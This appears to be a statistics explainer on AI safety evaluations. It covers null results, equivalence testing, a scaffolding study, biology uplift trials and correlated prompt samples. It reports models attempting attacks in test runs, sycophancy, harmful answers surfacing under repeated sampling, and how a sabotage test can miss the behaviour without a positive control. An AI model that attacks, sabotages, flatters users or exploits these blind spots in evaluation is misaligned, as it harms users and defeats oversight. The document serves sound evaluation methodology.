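A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at that answer. Pan and Pan tested faithfulness with arithmetic problems made of several linked steps. They replaced one intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the correct answer to the altered problem. Some researchers calculate the faithfulness score only from problems the model originally solved, and Pan and Pan wanted to know how much this restriction distorts the score.

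GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, solved 515 of 1,000 original problems. It responded correctly to the change in 299 of those 515 (58.1 percent) and in 507 of the full 1,000 (50.7 percent). Leaving out the unsolved problems therefore distorted the score upward by 7.4 points.

| Model | Pilot | Final run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +8.8 points, n = 100 | +7.4 points, n = 1,000 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | +3.8 points, n = 100 | +6.0 points, n = 300 |
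| glm-5.2 | +1.6 points, n = 100 | +1.6 points, n = 100 |
| qwen3.8-max | 0.0 points, n = 20 | 0.0 points, n = 20 |

GLM-5.3's pilot gap had a 95 percent interval from −1.5 to +19.1 points. Since the interval includes zero, a short summary could have reported no significant distortion. At full scale, the interval was +4.3 to +10.4 points, with a p-value below 0.0001. The estimate hardly changed, but the interval was narrower by a factor of 3.4, close to the 3.2 (the square root of ten) expected from a tenfold increase in sample size.

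Pan and Pan do not state whether the 1,000 problems include the pilot's 100, so the final run may not be an independent replication. Any overlap would have little effect on the estimate. If all 100 are included, the other 900 would need a gap of about 7.2 points to produce the overall gap of 7.4. When Pan and Pan excluded one batch of 100 that had needed duplicates removed, the gap was 7.3 points, but they do not identify that batch as the pilot.

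The zero difference for qwen3.8-max is the least informative null result in the table, though it looks like the cleanest. The model solved all 20 problems, so excluding unsolved problems removed nothing and the two percentages had to be equal. A thousand problems at that level of difficulty would also have given zero. Pan and Pan give no power figure for this model and present the run as a check on their method.

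The final results for glm-5.2 have the same sample size and estimate as the pilot, so Pan and Pan apparently never scaled this run up. The interval runs from −3.4 to +6.6 points, so the distortion could be zero or as large as deepseek-v4-flash's. How much a null result excludes depends on more than sample size. The glm-5.2 interval is half as wide as the GLM-5.3 pilot's, although both runs used 100 problems. glm-5.2 solved 79 percent of its problems, so the restriction removed fewer of them and the gap varied less by chance.

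The results also don't show that the restriction distorts scores for some models and not others. The gap was significant for deepseek-v4-flash (+6.0 points, p = 0.046) and not for deepseek-v4-pro (+2.4 points with 200 problems, p = 0.34), but chance could easily produce the 3.6-point difference between those estimates. For their main analysis, Pan and Pan had planned a pooled test of the four models that made some errors, and they found a clear association.

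### No difference found, or a difference shown to be small

A non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. To claim that two models are about equally safe, evaluators have to show with an equivalence test that the data are incompatible with any difference large enough to matter. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for an absent capability, an equivalence test starts by assuming what the evaluators hope to rule out, in this case a difference that large.

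The evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the true difference could be as high as the margin, and the other whether it could be as low as minus the margin. If both tests reject these possibilities at the 5 percent level, the evaluators can declare the groups equivalent. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margins gives the same answer. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error at one end. *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) traces the approach to drug trials, where companies had to show that two formulations of a medicine produce sufficiently similar average responses, and then adapts TOST to confidential data.

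*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control policies, gives three possible verdicts for comparing two methods with a margin of 3 percentage points. The methods are equivalent if the interval for their difference lies entirely inside ±3 points, and different if it lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Many results that researchers summarise as "no significant difference" are inconclusive by this standard.

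Whether two groups count as equivalent depends on the margin. Mythos 5.1 attempted one attack in 300 runs and Opus 5.5 attempted none in 300, a non-significant difference. If the runs are treated as independent, a standard method gives a 90 percent interval for the difference of about −0.6 to +1.5 percentage points. The two models are therefore equivalent at a margin of 2 points, but the comparison is inconclusive at a margin of 1. A margin of 2 points would be hard to defend here, since it is six times the higher of the two observed rates. Two pilots of ten runs each with no attempted attacks would give an interval of about ±21 points, too wide to show equivalence at any useful margin.

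Evaluators also have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the data, or they can pick one that fits the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins afterwards, as the smallest that would contain each interval, so it claims only to exclude larger effects, not to establish equivalence. One of its comparisons, with 33 observations, found a difference of −0.08 standard deviations. The data exclude only differences beyond ±0.43, so the paper classes the result as inconclusive.

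Showing equivalence usually takes more data than finding a difference of the same size. If two versions both have a harm rate of 1 percent, ruling out a half-percentage-point difference in either direction with 80 percent power takes about 6,800 prompts per group, compared with 3,679 to detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

### The scaffolding study

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used an equivalence test at full scale to find out whether scaffolds change the results of AI safety tests. A scaffold is the software around a model that organises its work, for example by splitting up a task or asking for a second opinion. Developers mostly test models without one. Each of six models answered 2,617 test items on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals, both directly and through each of three scaffolds, for a total of 62,808 observations.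 Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data.

An early analysis showed no significant effect from the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. The share of safe answers fell by 0.6 points, and this difference passed the equivalence test. Passing that test supported the claim that any average effect was small, which non-significance alone could not have done.

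The revised analysis excludes 2,696 records, including 2,000 that the wrong Gemini model had answered, and leaves 60,112.

| Scaffold | Change in safe answers | Interval | Verdict at ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates reasoning with simple tools) | −0.8 points | −1.19 to −0.30 (90 percent) | Equivalent |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 points | −1.37 to −0.28 (90 percent) | Equivalent |
| Map-reduce (splits the question into parts) | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 (95 percent) | Different |

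The falls for ReAct and multi-agent are now statistically significant, so they are no longer null results. Both still pass the equivalence test, so the change to significance made little practical difference. A large enough sample can show both that a difference exists and that it is small.

The study also contains a null result that does not show equivalence. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On factual questions about AI, the score differed by −1.0 points, close to the −0.8 points for the two scaffolds. But this comparison used only ten questions, and its 95 percent interval runs from −16 to +15 points. In a blog post about the project, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras called the result flat and used it to argue that the open-ended scoring was not simply more lenient. The revised paper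 states that the result does not establish equivalence, which weakens that argument.

The main equivalence result applies only to an average. Only four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use on a single benchmark pass at ±2 points. With the multi-agent scaffold, Llama 4's rate of safe answers rose by 3.8 points, while the rates for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each fell by 3.9 points. The blog post calls the aggregate equivalence "misleading".

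Sycophancy under map-reduce is the clearest case of opposite effects cancelling out. The average change was +0.4 points, far from significant, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. More data would have made the average more precise without revealing either change.

Testing each model separately on each benchmark avoids this problem but has less power. With 500 items and a baseline of 90 percent safe answers, Gringras calculates that such a test could detect only drops of about 5.8 points or more, nearly three times the margin. Even if a model scored 90 percent both with and without the scaffold, the unpaired 90 percent interval would be about ±3.1 points, too wide to show equivalence. A study can therefore be full-scale for estimating the average effect but only pilot-scale for testing each model on each benchmark.

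### Power calculated from the observed effect

Putting the observed difference from a non-significant result into the power formula gives the study's "observed power". John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey showed in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this figure adds nothing to the p-value, because for a given test the p-value completely determines it. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50 percent, 0.3 to about 18 percent, and 0.5 to about 10 percent. Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, however large the study was.

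Higher observed power is a reason to trust a null result less, because it means the observed gap was larger relative to its uncertainty. Pan and Pan calculated power from their pilots' own effects and got 25 percent for GLM-5.3 and 6 percent for glm-5.2. GLM-5.3's pilot therefore gave more evidence of a gap, although its higher power could be misread as making its null result more trustworthy. Pan and Pan used the figures to plan larger runs, which raises different problems.

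A useful power calculation uses an effect size that doesn't come from the result under discussion, such as the smallest effect that would matter or an estimate from other data. For GLM-5.3, the full-scale run provides such an estimate. If the true gap is 7.4 points, a pilot of 100 problems had about a 30 percent chance of reaching significance, so a non-significant result was the most likely outcome. Kaur's reporting template includes a line labelled "observed power", but it requires an effect specified in advance, so it avoids the error of calculating power from the observed result. Once the data are in, the confidence interval shows more directly which effects remain possible.

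### Why small significant results exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described how a significant estimate from a small study tends to be too large and can even have the wrong sign.

The GLM-5.3 pilot's interval extended 10.3 points either side of the estimate, so a run with that much uncertainty could reach significance only if it measured a gap of more than 10.3 points. If the true gap is 7.4 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 39 percent, and significant results would average nearly 14 points.

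The exaggeration depends on power. These figures assume a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and a normally distributed estimate:

| Power | Average size of significant estimates, relative to the true effect | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 50 percent | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 30 percent | 1.8 times | about 0.1 percent |
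| 10 percent | 3.7 times | about 5 percent |

The distortion comes from selecting results by their significance. Pan and Pan reported all their pilots, significant or not, and the estimates moved in both directions at the larger size. GLM-5.3's fell from 8.8 to 7.4 points, while deepseek-v4-flash's rose from 3.8 to 6.0. If researchers publish or act on only the significant pilots, the estimates from those pilots will be too large as a group.

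A small trial that finds a significant benefit from a new safeguard probably overstates the benefit, and a small study that finds a significant rise in risk probably overstates the rise. A null result from a small study leaves open whether there is any effect. A significant result from such a study usually has the direction right, unless power was very low, but its estimate of the size is unreliable. That result may be enough to justify a larger study, but not to decide whether a safeguard reduces harm enough for a developer to release the model.

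## Biology uplift trials with 10 and 153 participants

In biosecurity, "uplift" is the amount by which access to an AI system improves what a person can do. The fear is that a language model could guide an untrained person through laboratory work that used to require an expert, including making a dangerous virus. Two randomised trials, one with 10 participants and one with 153, measured uplift in real laboratories, using low-risk tasks in place of dangerous ones. Both compared novices who could use language models and the internet with novices who could use only the internet, and neither found a significant difference.

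### The text-based trials of 2024

Earlier trials judged participants' written work. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 participants on the steps of creating a biological threat and reported that access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant uplift in accuracy over internet access alone. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had participants plan attacks and found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a language model.

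"At most mild" is a claim about an upper limit, which a non-significant result can't support by itself. If OpenAI split its 100 participants evenly, the trial had 80 percent power only for differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, object to this kind of trial for a different reason. Describing how to make something dangerous is far easier than making it, especially for a person with no laboratory skills, so a trial of written plans can't measure the uplift that matters most. Adding participants would not fix this problem. The team ran a small laboratory trial instead.

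### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly gave five access to the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five only the internet. All ten attempted the same widely used three-day procedure, in which each day's work depended on success the day before.

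On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With groups this small, chance quite often produces a gap of 40 percentage points. Suppose the model made no difference, and the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. Those four could be distributed among the ten places in 210 equally likely ways, and in 55 of them at least three land in the model group. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it gives a one-sided p-value of 55/210, or 0.26.

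With five people per group, only an extreme result can reach significance at the 5 percent level. If nobody in the internet group finishes, at least four people in the model group must finish. If one person in the internet group finishes, all five in the model group must finish. If two or more in the internet group finish, even all five finishing in the model group would not be significant.

A pilot of this size would therefore miss most real effects. If the true success rates matched the observed 20 and 60 percent, it would reach significance only 14 percent of the time. Even if the model enabled every novice to finish, that would rise only to 74 percent, so with a 20 percent base rate the design could not detect an effect of any size with 80 percent power.

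The pilot's non-significant result is also weak evidence for uplift, so it is not reassuring. The odds of finishing are the probability of finishing divided by the probability of not finishing. Given that four people finished in all, a three-to-one split is 1.7 times as likely if the model doubles those odds as it is if the model has no effect. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 63 percent.

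Small changes in the definition of success can shrink the gap. A final laboratory test failed to confirm the product of one of the three people in the model group who succeeded on the first attempt. If only confirmed products count, the first-attempt result was two successes in the model group and one in the internet group. The count after two attempts is unclear. According to the text, one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but the text also gives a total of three of five. In the table of individual results, three people in the internet group passed every stage, but the final test confirmed only two of them. In the model group, four passed every stage and the test confirmed three. If only two people in the internet group finished, against four in the model group, the gap is still two people and the one-sided p-value is still 0.26. On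 every other count, the groups differ by one person and the p-value is 0.5.

Staff also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably made the internet group more successful than unaided novices would have been. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift and say that measuring its size would take more people. The results are also consistent with no uplift. The study still succeeded as a pilot in the strict sense, because it tested whether such a trial was possible and showed that the chosen procedure was too easy for people without the model.

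### The Active Site trial

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, ran a larger trial with 153 participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

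The trial had most features of a full-scale run. The team registered the design beforehand, chose the sample size with a power calculation and fixed the analysis plan before anyone knew which results came from which group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The team did lower the success threshold for one task after the study ended, but before unblinding.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of 77 people in the model group completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent).

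| | Los Alamos pilot | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, internet only | 1 of 5 | 5 of 76 |
| Finished, with models | 3 of 5 | 4 of 77 |
| Difference | +40 points | −1.4 points |
| 95 percent interval | −16 to +73 points | −9.9 to +6.9 points |
| One-sided p-value | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Both intervals use Newcombe's method. The larger trial's interval is about a fifth as wide, partly because it had more participants and partly because success rates near zero vary less by chance. The pilot's interval includes an uplift of 70 percentage points, while the larger trial's upper limit is about 7.

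The two trials point in opposite directions, but they don't contradict each other. Their intervals overlap, and they used different models, tasks and rules about help from staff.

### Why 153 participants were still too few

Hong and colleagues also report the result as a risk ratio, the completion rate in the model group divided by the rate in the internet group. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to the models could therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

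The team estimated from pilot simulations that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. To have 90 percent power to detect that difference, it planned for about 75 people per group. At the estimated rates, about 45 people in total would have finished, but only nine did.

| Task | Planned: internet, models | Observed: internet, models |
|---|---|---|
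| Cell culture | 53 percent, 58 percent | 55 percent, 69 percent |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5 percent, 85.5 percent | 18 percent, 16 percent |
| Virus production | 42 percent, 63 percent | 12 percent, 18 percent |
| All three | 18.8 percent, 40.4 percent | 6.6 percent, 5.2 percent |

The estimate for cell culture without a model was almost exactly right, but the estimates for the other two tasks were about three times too high. Because participants had to succeed at all three tasks, few in either group had a realistic chance of finishing. Hong and colleagues say novices found the work much harder than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested, and that larger pilots may be needed to estimate base rates.

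They calculate that, at the observed base rate, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent. Power to detect a tripling was 73 percent. These effect sizes are hypothetical, so the figures avoid the circularity of "observed power". They still seem too high, because the team had so few completions that it replaced the test it first registered with Fisher's exact test, which is stricter. Recalculating with that test gives about 23 percent power for a doubling and 59 percent for a tripling. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting a doubling with 80 percent power would have required about 316 people per group.

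A trial with low power still provides some evidence. Given that nine people finished, the observed split is 0.42 times as likely if the models double the odds as if they do nothing, and 0.16 times as likely if they triple them. Someone who initially considered a doubling and no effect equally likely would now give the doubling a probability of about 30 percent. The same comparison for a tripling gives about 14 percent. The trial is therefore moderate evidence against a large relative effect and weak evidence against a doubling.

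How much the trial rules out also depends on whether we compare the completion rates by their difference or their ratio. The team had planned to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a gain of 21.6 points. The interval for the difference excludes a gain that large, since it stops at 6.9 points. But the same rise is a ratio of 2.15, which the trial doesn't exclude because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The difference in rates is more useful for predicting how many such novices would finish in eight weeks. The ratio may be the better guide for people with more time or skill, who would succeed more often in any case, and the trial leaves it very uncertain.

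### What the other outcomes add

Completing three hard tasks is rare, so Hong and colleagues also analyzed more common outcomes. In cell culture, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates was significant, at 80 to 62.5 percent (P = 0.025). This was one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for their number.

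The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access raises the success rate at all is 85.5 percent.

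The pooled estimate changes the best guess from slight hindrance to modest help. It also raises the lower limit from 0.24 to 0.74, which makes a serious hindrance unlikely. But the upper limit is 2.62 in both analyses, so pooling does no more to rule out a large benefit from the models, which is the outcome biosecurity researchers fear. The pooled ratio also concerns success on a typical task, while the registered one concerns completion of all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

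They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, because the same people appear at every step and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. When they analysed how far each participant got, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

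In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices on-screen biology questions and computer tasks, with some of the same mid-2025 models. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study found a clear effect with only 57 participants because the effect was large and ten participants answered questions repeatedly under both conditions. The Active Site result is therefore not evidence that the models lacked useful knowledge. Uplift in the laboratory could still be much smaller than uplift on screen, and there is only a small gap between the two intervals.

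### How people read the result

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". They also call the trial underpowered and say that low completion rates limit how informative it is. The conclusion is fair for the absolute difference but too strong if "substantially" includes doubling a low rate.

In a summary for general readers, Active Site warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the model group would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The summary gives the likely range of uplift as 0.69 to 2.4, from the Bayesian analysis, and omits the much wider interval from the registered analysis. Active Site claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems about right. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports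 that the models gave no significant uplift, and that four people finished with them and five without. A careful reader can see from these counts how few successes there were, but the article gives no interval and no warning about statistical power.

The clearest record of how the result changed opinions is a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to predict the outcome beforehand: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

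| Median prediction of core-task completion | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

After learning the result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

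This modest response seems reasonable. The forecasters mostly learned how poorly novices did in general, which a trial of this size can measure much better than the ratio between the groups. The 95 percent interval for the model group's completion rate runs from 2.0 to 12.6 percent, which excludes both the median forecaster's prediction of 27 percent and the superforecasters' 16 percent. The internet group's interval, from 2.8 to 14.5 percent, includes the median prediction of 12 percent. So the forecasters clearly overestimated how well novices with models would do, but may have been roughly right about novices without them.

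Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, makes a similar case in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He calls the result "very informative" because it surprised most experts and forecasters and established a baseline for novice ability, which people had disagreed about. Both reasons would hold even if the trial had little power to detect uplift. A null result can be informative about how often novices succeed without showing whether a model doubles that rate.

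Righetti adds that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice working alone, and that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so heavier use might not have helped. He also told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. Nine successes among 153 people show that novices can succeed, whatever the rate, although five of the nine had no model to help them.

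### Description instead of power

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a different lesson from their pilot. They argue that uplift studies should record in detail what people do, where they make mistakes and how the model contributes, instead of seeking statistical power or testing hypotheses. They say people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for such tests, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They also think nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

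In an early version of the Los Alamos study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Observation was enough to find this error, without a control group or significance test. The finding also suggested a possible safeguard, since a model that refused to explain how to operate laboratory equipment might be much less useful to an untrained attacker.

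Describing what participants did can be useful in larger studies too. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials for molecular cloning, of whom 12 completed the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice on a step that people could do entirely on a computer.

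Whether the null result would hold for future models depends on why participants failed. Better models would probably help if wrong answers caused many of the failures, but might not help much if a lack of manual skill caused most of them. Without the notebooks, no increase in sample size would have revealed the cause.

But the counts of bad choices come from the model group, so they can't show a net effect of the models without a comparison to how often the internet group made the same mistakes. At Los Alamos, watching the volunteers struggle with bad instructions could have suggested that AI was a hindrance, but the completion counts for the later version leaned toward AI being a help.

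Descriptive studies also need enough participants. A problem that affects one user in five has a 33 percent chance of not appearing among five users. Romero-Severson and colleagues recognise that a larger study is better, other things being equal. They suggest making the model group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure would make about a hundred attempts, so the study should have at least a hundred people to catch successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. Yet a study of a hundred people would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no success that rare, and without a control group of similar size, it couldn't show that the model had caused any success it did see.

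The differences in aptitude they cite are also a reason to randomise and to recruit more participants, since with five per group, one or two gifted people can decide the result. The claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which is a yes-or-no decision.

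The practical objection, that powerful trials are too hard to run, is stronger. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti replies that leading biology benchmarks cost about as much and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. He recommends running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each new model. Researchers could also keep detailed records during these trials, as they did in the one that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed.

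### Trials of newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the researchers found in earlier models, and handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. Joe Torres, another senior author of the Active Site trial, also told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers. According to the article, Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

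A repeat of the same size would probably detect an uplift only if the models have improved substantially. Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the assessment of risk. Detecting that from a base rate of 6.6 percent would take about 63 people per group, so a repeat would probably detect it. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted a much smaller uplift, with a completion rate with models of 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 11 percent would take about 500 people per group, so if the forecasters are right, another trial with 153 people would most likely produce another null result.

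## When the number of runs misstates the amount of evidence

### Prompts that resemble each other

If a model has no failures on a thousand prompts, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent, but only if the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors usually write a modest number of templates and vary the wording. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information.

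Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two prompts from the same family are no more likely to have the same outcome than two from different families, and 1 when a whole family always passes or fails together. If one outcome has variance σ², the average of m unrelated outcomes has variance σ²/m. If the m outcomes come from one family, each is correlated with the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give as much information.

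With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29 percent of the nominal one. A suite of 1,000 prompts in 40 families therefore has an effective sample size of about 294. Writing more variants of the same templates could not raise this above 40/0.1, or 400, at this correlation. Adding 40 new families of 25 prompts would double the effective sample size from 294 to 588.

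The design effect describes the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that it is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between families, estimates that chance better. For 1,000 prompts in 40 families with no failures and ρ = 0.1, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.6 percent. That is twice the bound for independent prompts, but below the 1.0 percent that comes from treating the sample as 294 independent prompts.

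Both corrections require a value for ρ. Evaluators can't estimate it from a run with no failures, because such a run doesn't show whether failures cluster. They have to estimate ρ from another model's failures on the same prompts or assume a pessimistic value.

### Failures per prompt and failures per response

Several responses to one prompt also form a family. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

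Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. The card also says that one of the flagged prompts produced problematic responses in about half of its samples, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

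The rate per prompt shows how widely the model is vulnerable across requests, while the rate per response is closer to what users experience. The rate per prompt also tends to rise with the number of responses sampled, so it means little unless the evaluators report that number. If Claude 2 had given no harmful responses, the upper bound would have been 0.18 percent treating the 1,640 responses as independent and 0.91 percent counting only the 328 prompts.

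### Sampling the same prompt many times

Most benchmarks sample only one or a few responses per prompt, which can hide intermittent failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts. With three samples per pair, 81.7 percent of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then took 20 to 100 samples per prompt, using fewer at higher temperatures (settings that make a model's output more random).

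Prompts that had looked safe often turned out to fail intermittently, even at temperature zero, where output should vary least. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar scores on the shallow test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two on the deeper test.

Broadwater does not report how many of the clean pairs later failed, so we can't convert the 81.7 percent into a rate of false reassurance. That rate could be high, since a prompt that produces a failure 10 percent of the time passes all three samples 73 percent of the time.

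Broadwater also reports that estimated failure probabilities rose with the number of samples. An average rate should not rise this way, because three samples give a noisier estimate than a hundred but not, on average, a lower one. The share of prompts with at least one failure, however, must rise as samples are added.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, generated by taking the most likely word at each step, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0 percent got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

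Some of this increase could be scoring error. With this many samples, an automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Scoring errors can therefore easily distort the share of requests with any harmful answer when there are many samples, and the estimated probability for each request is more informative.

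Running each prompt many times gives much more information about those prompts than about any others. Suppose a team can do 1,000 runs and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Running ten prompts 100 times each gives an effective sample of only about 20 for estimating the average failure rate, compared with 1,000 for unrelated prompts run once each. The ten-prompt design is better only for measuring how reliably the model handles those ten prompts.

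### Tests that cannot bring out the behaviour

If a test gives the behaviour no chance to appear, a larger or more varied sample adds no evidence about whether the agent would do it. Suppose an agent could sabotage a project only by editing a file, and the test environment makes that file read-only. The test will record no sabotage, whether it is run ten times or a million.

To account for this, Kaur replaces the model's failure rate with two elicitation rates. One, q₁, is the probability that a trial of the test brings out the harm if the model is dangerous. The other, q₀, is the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is then

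[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

When the two rates are equal, this ratio is 1 for every n, so the null result is no evidence. Both rates are zero in the test with the read-only file. They would also be equal if an attack succeeded against 90 percent of safe models and 90 percent of dangerous ones. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a failed attack reassuring.

Estimating q₁ requires running a positive control, a model known to show the behaviour, through the same test. Mythos 5, with its 60 percent attack rate, can serve as one for the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity scenarios. If runs were independent, a model that behaved like Mythos 5 would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of completing ten without an attack. Without a control, ten clean runs would be almost impossible to interpret. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but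 almost never report how often their tests detect the behaviour in them.

The control result has its own sampling error. If a test brings out the behaviour in nine of ten control trials, the 95 percent lower bound on q₁ is about 61 percent. The control also has to resemble the model under test, since a test that catches an obvious saboteur may miss a careful one. The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because evaluators need a model they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀ when there is no good estimate. Doing so understates how well the test separates the two cases.

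### When the known case scores lower than chance

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that showed that a measurement was useless. Interpretability researchers often represent a concept as a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They can measure how much of one direction lies within a set of others, for instance to test whether a model's decision to refuse a request draws on its representation of morality.

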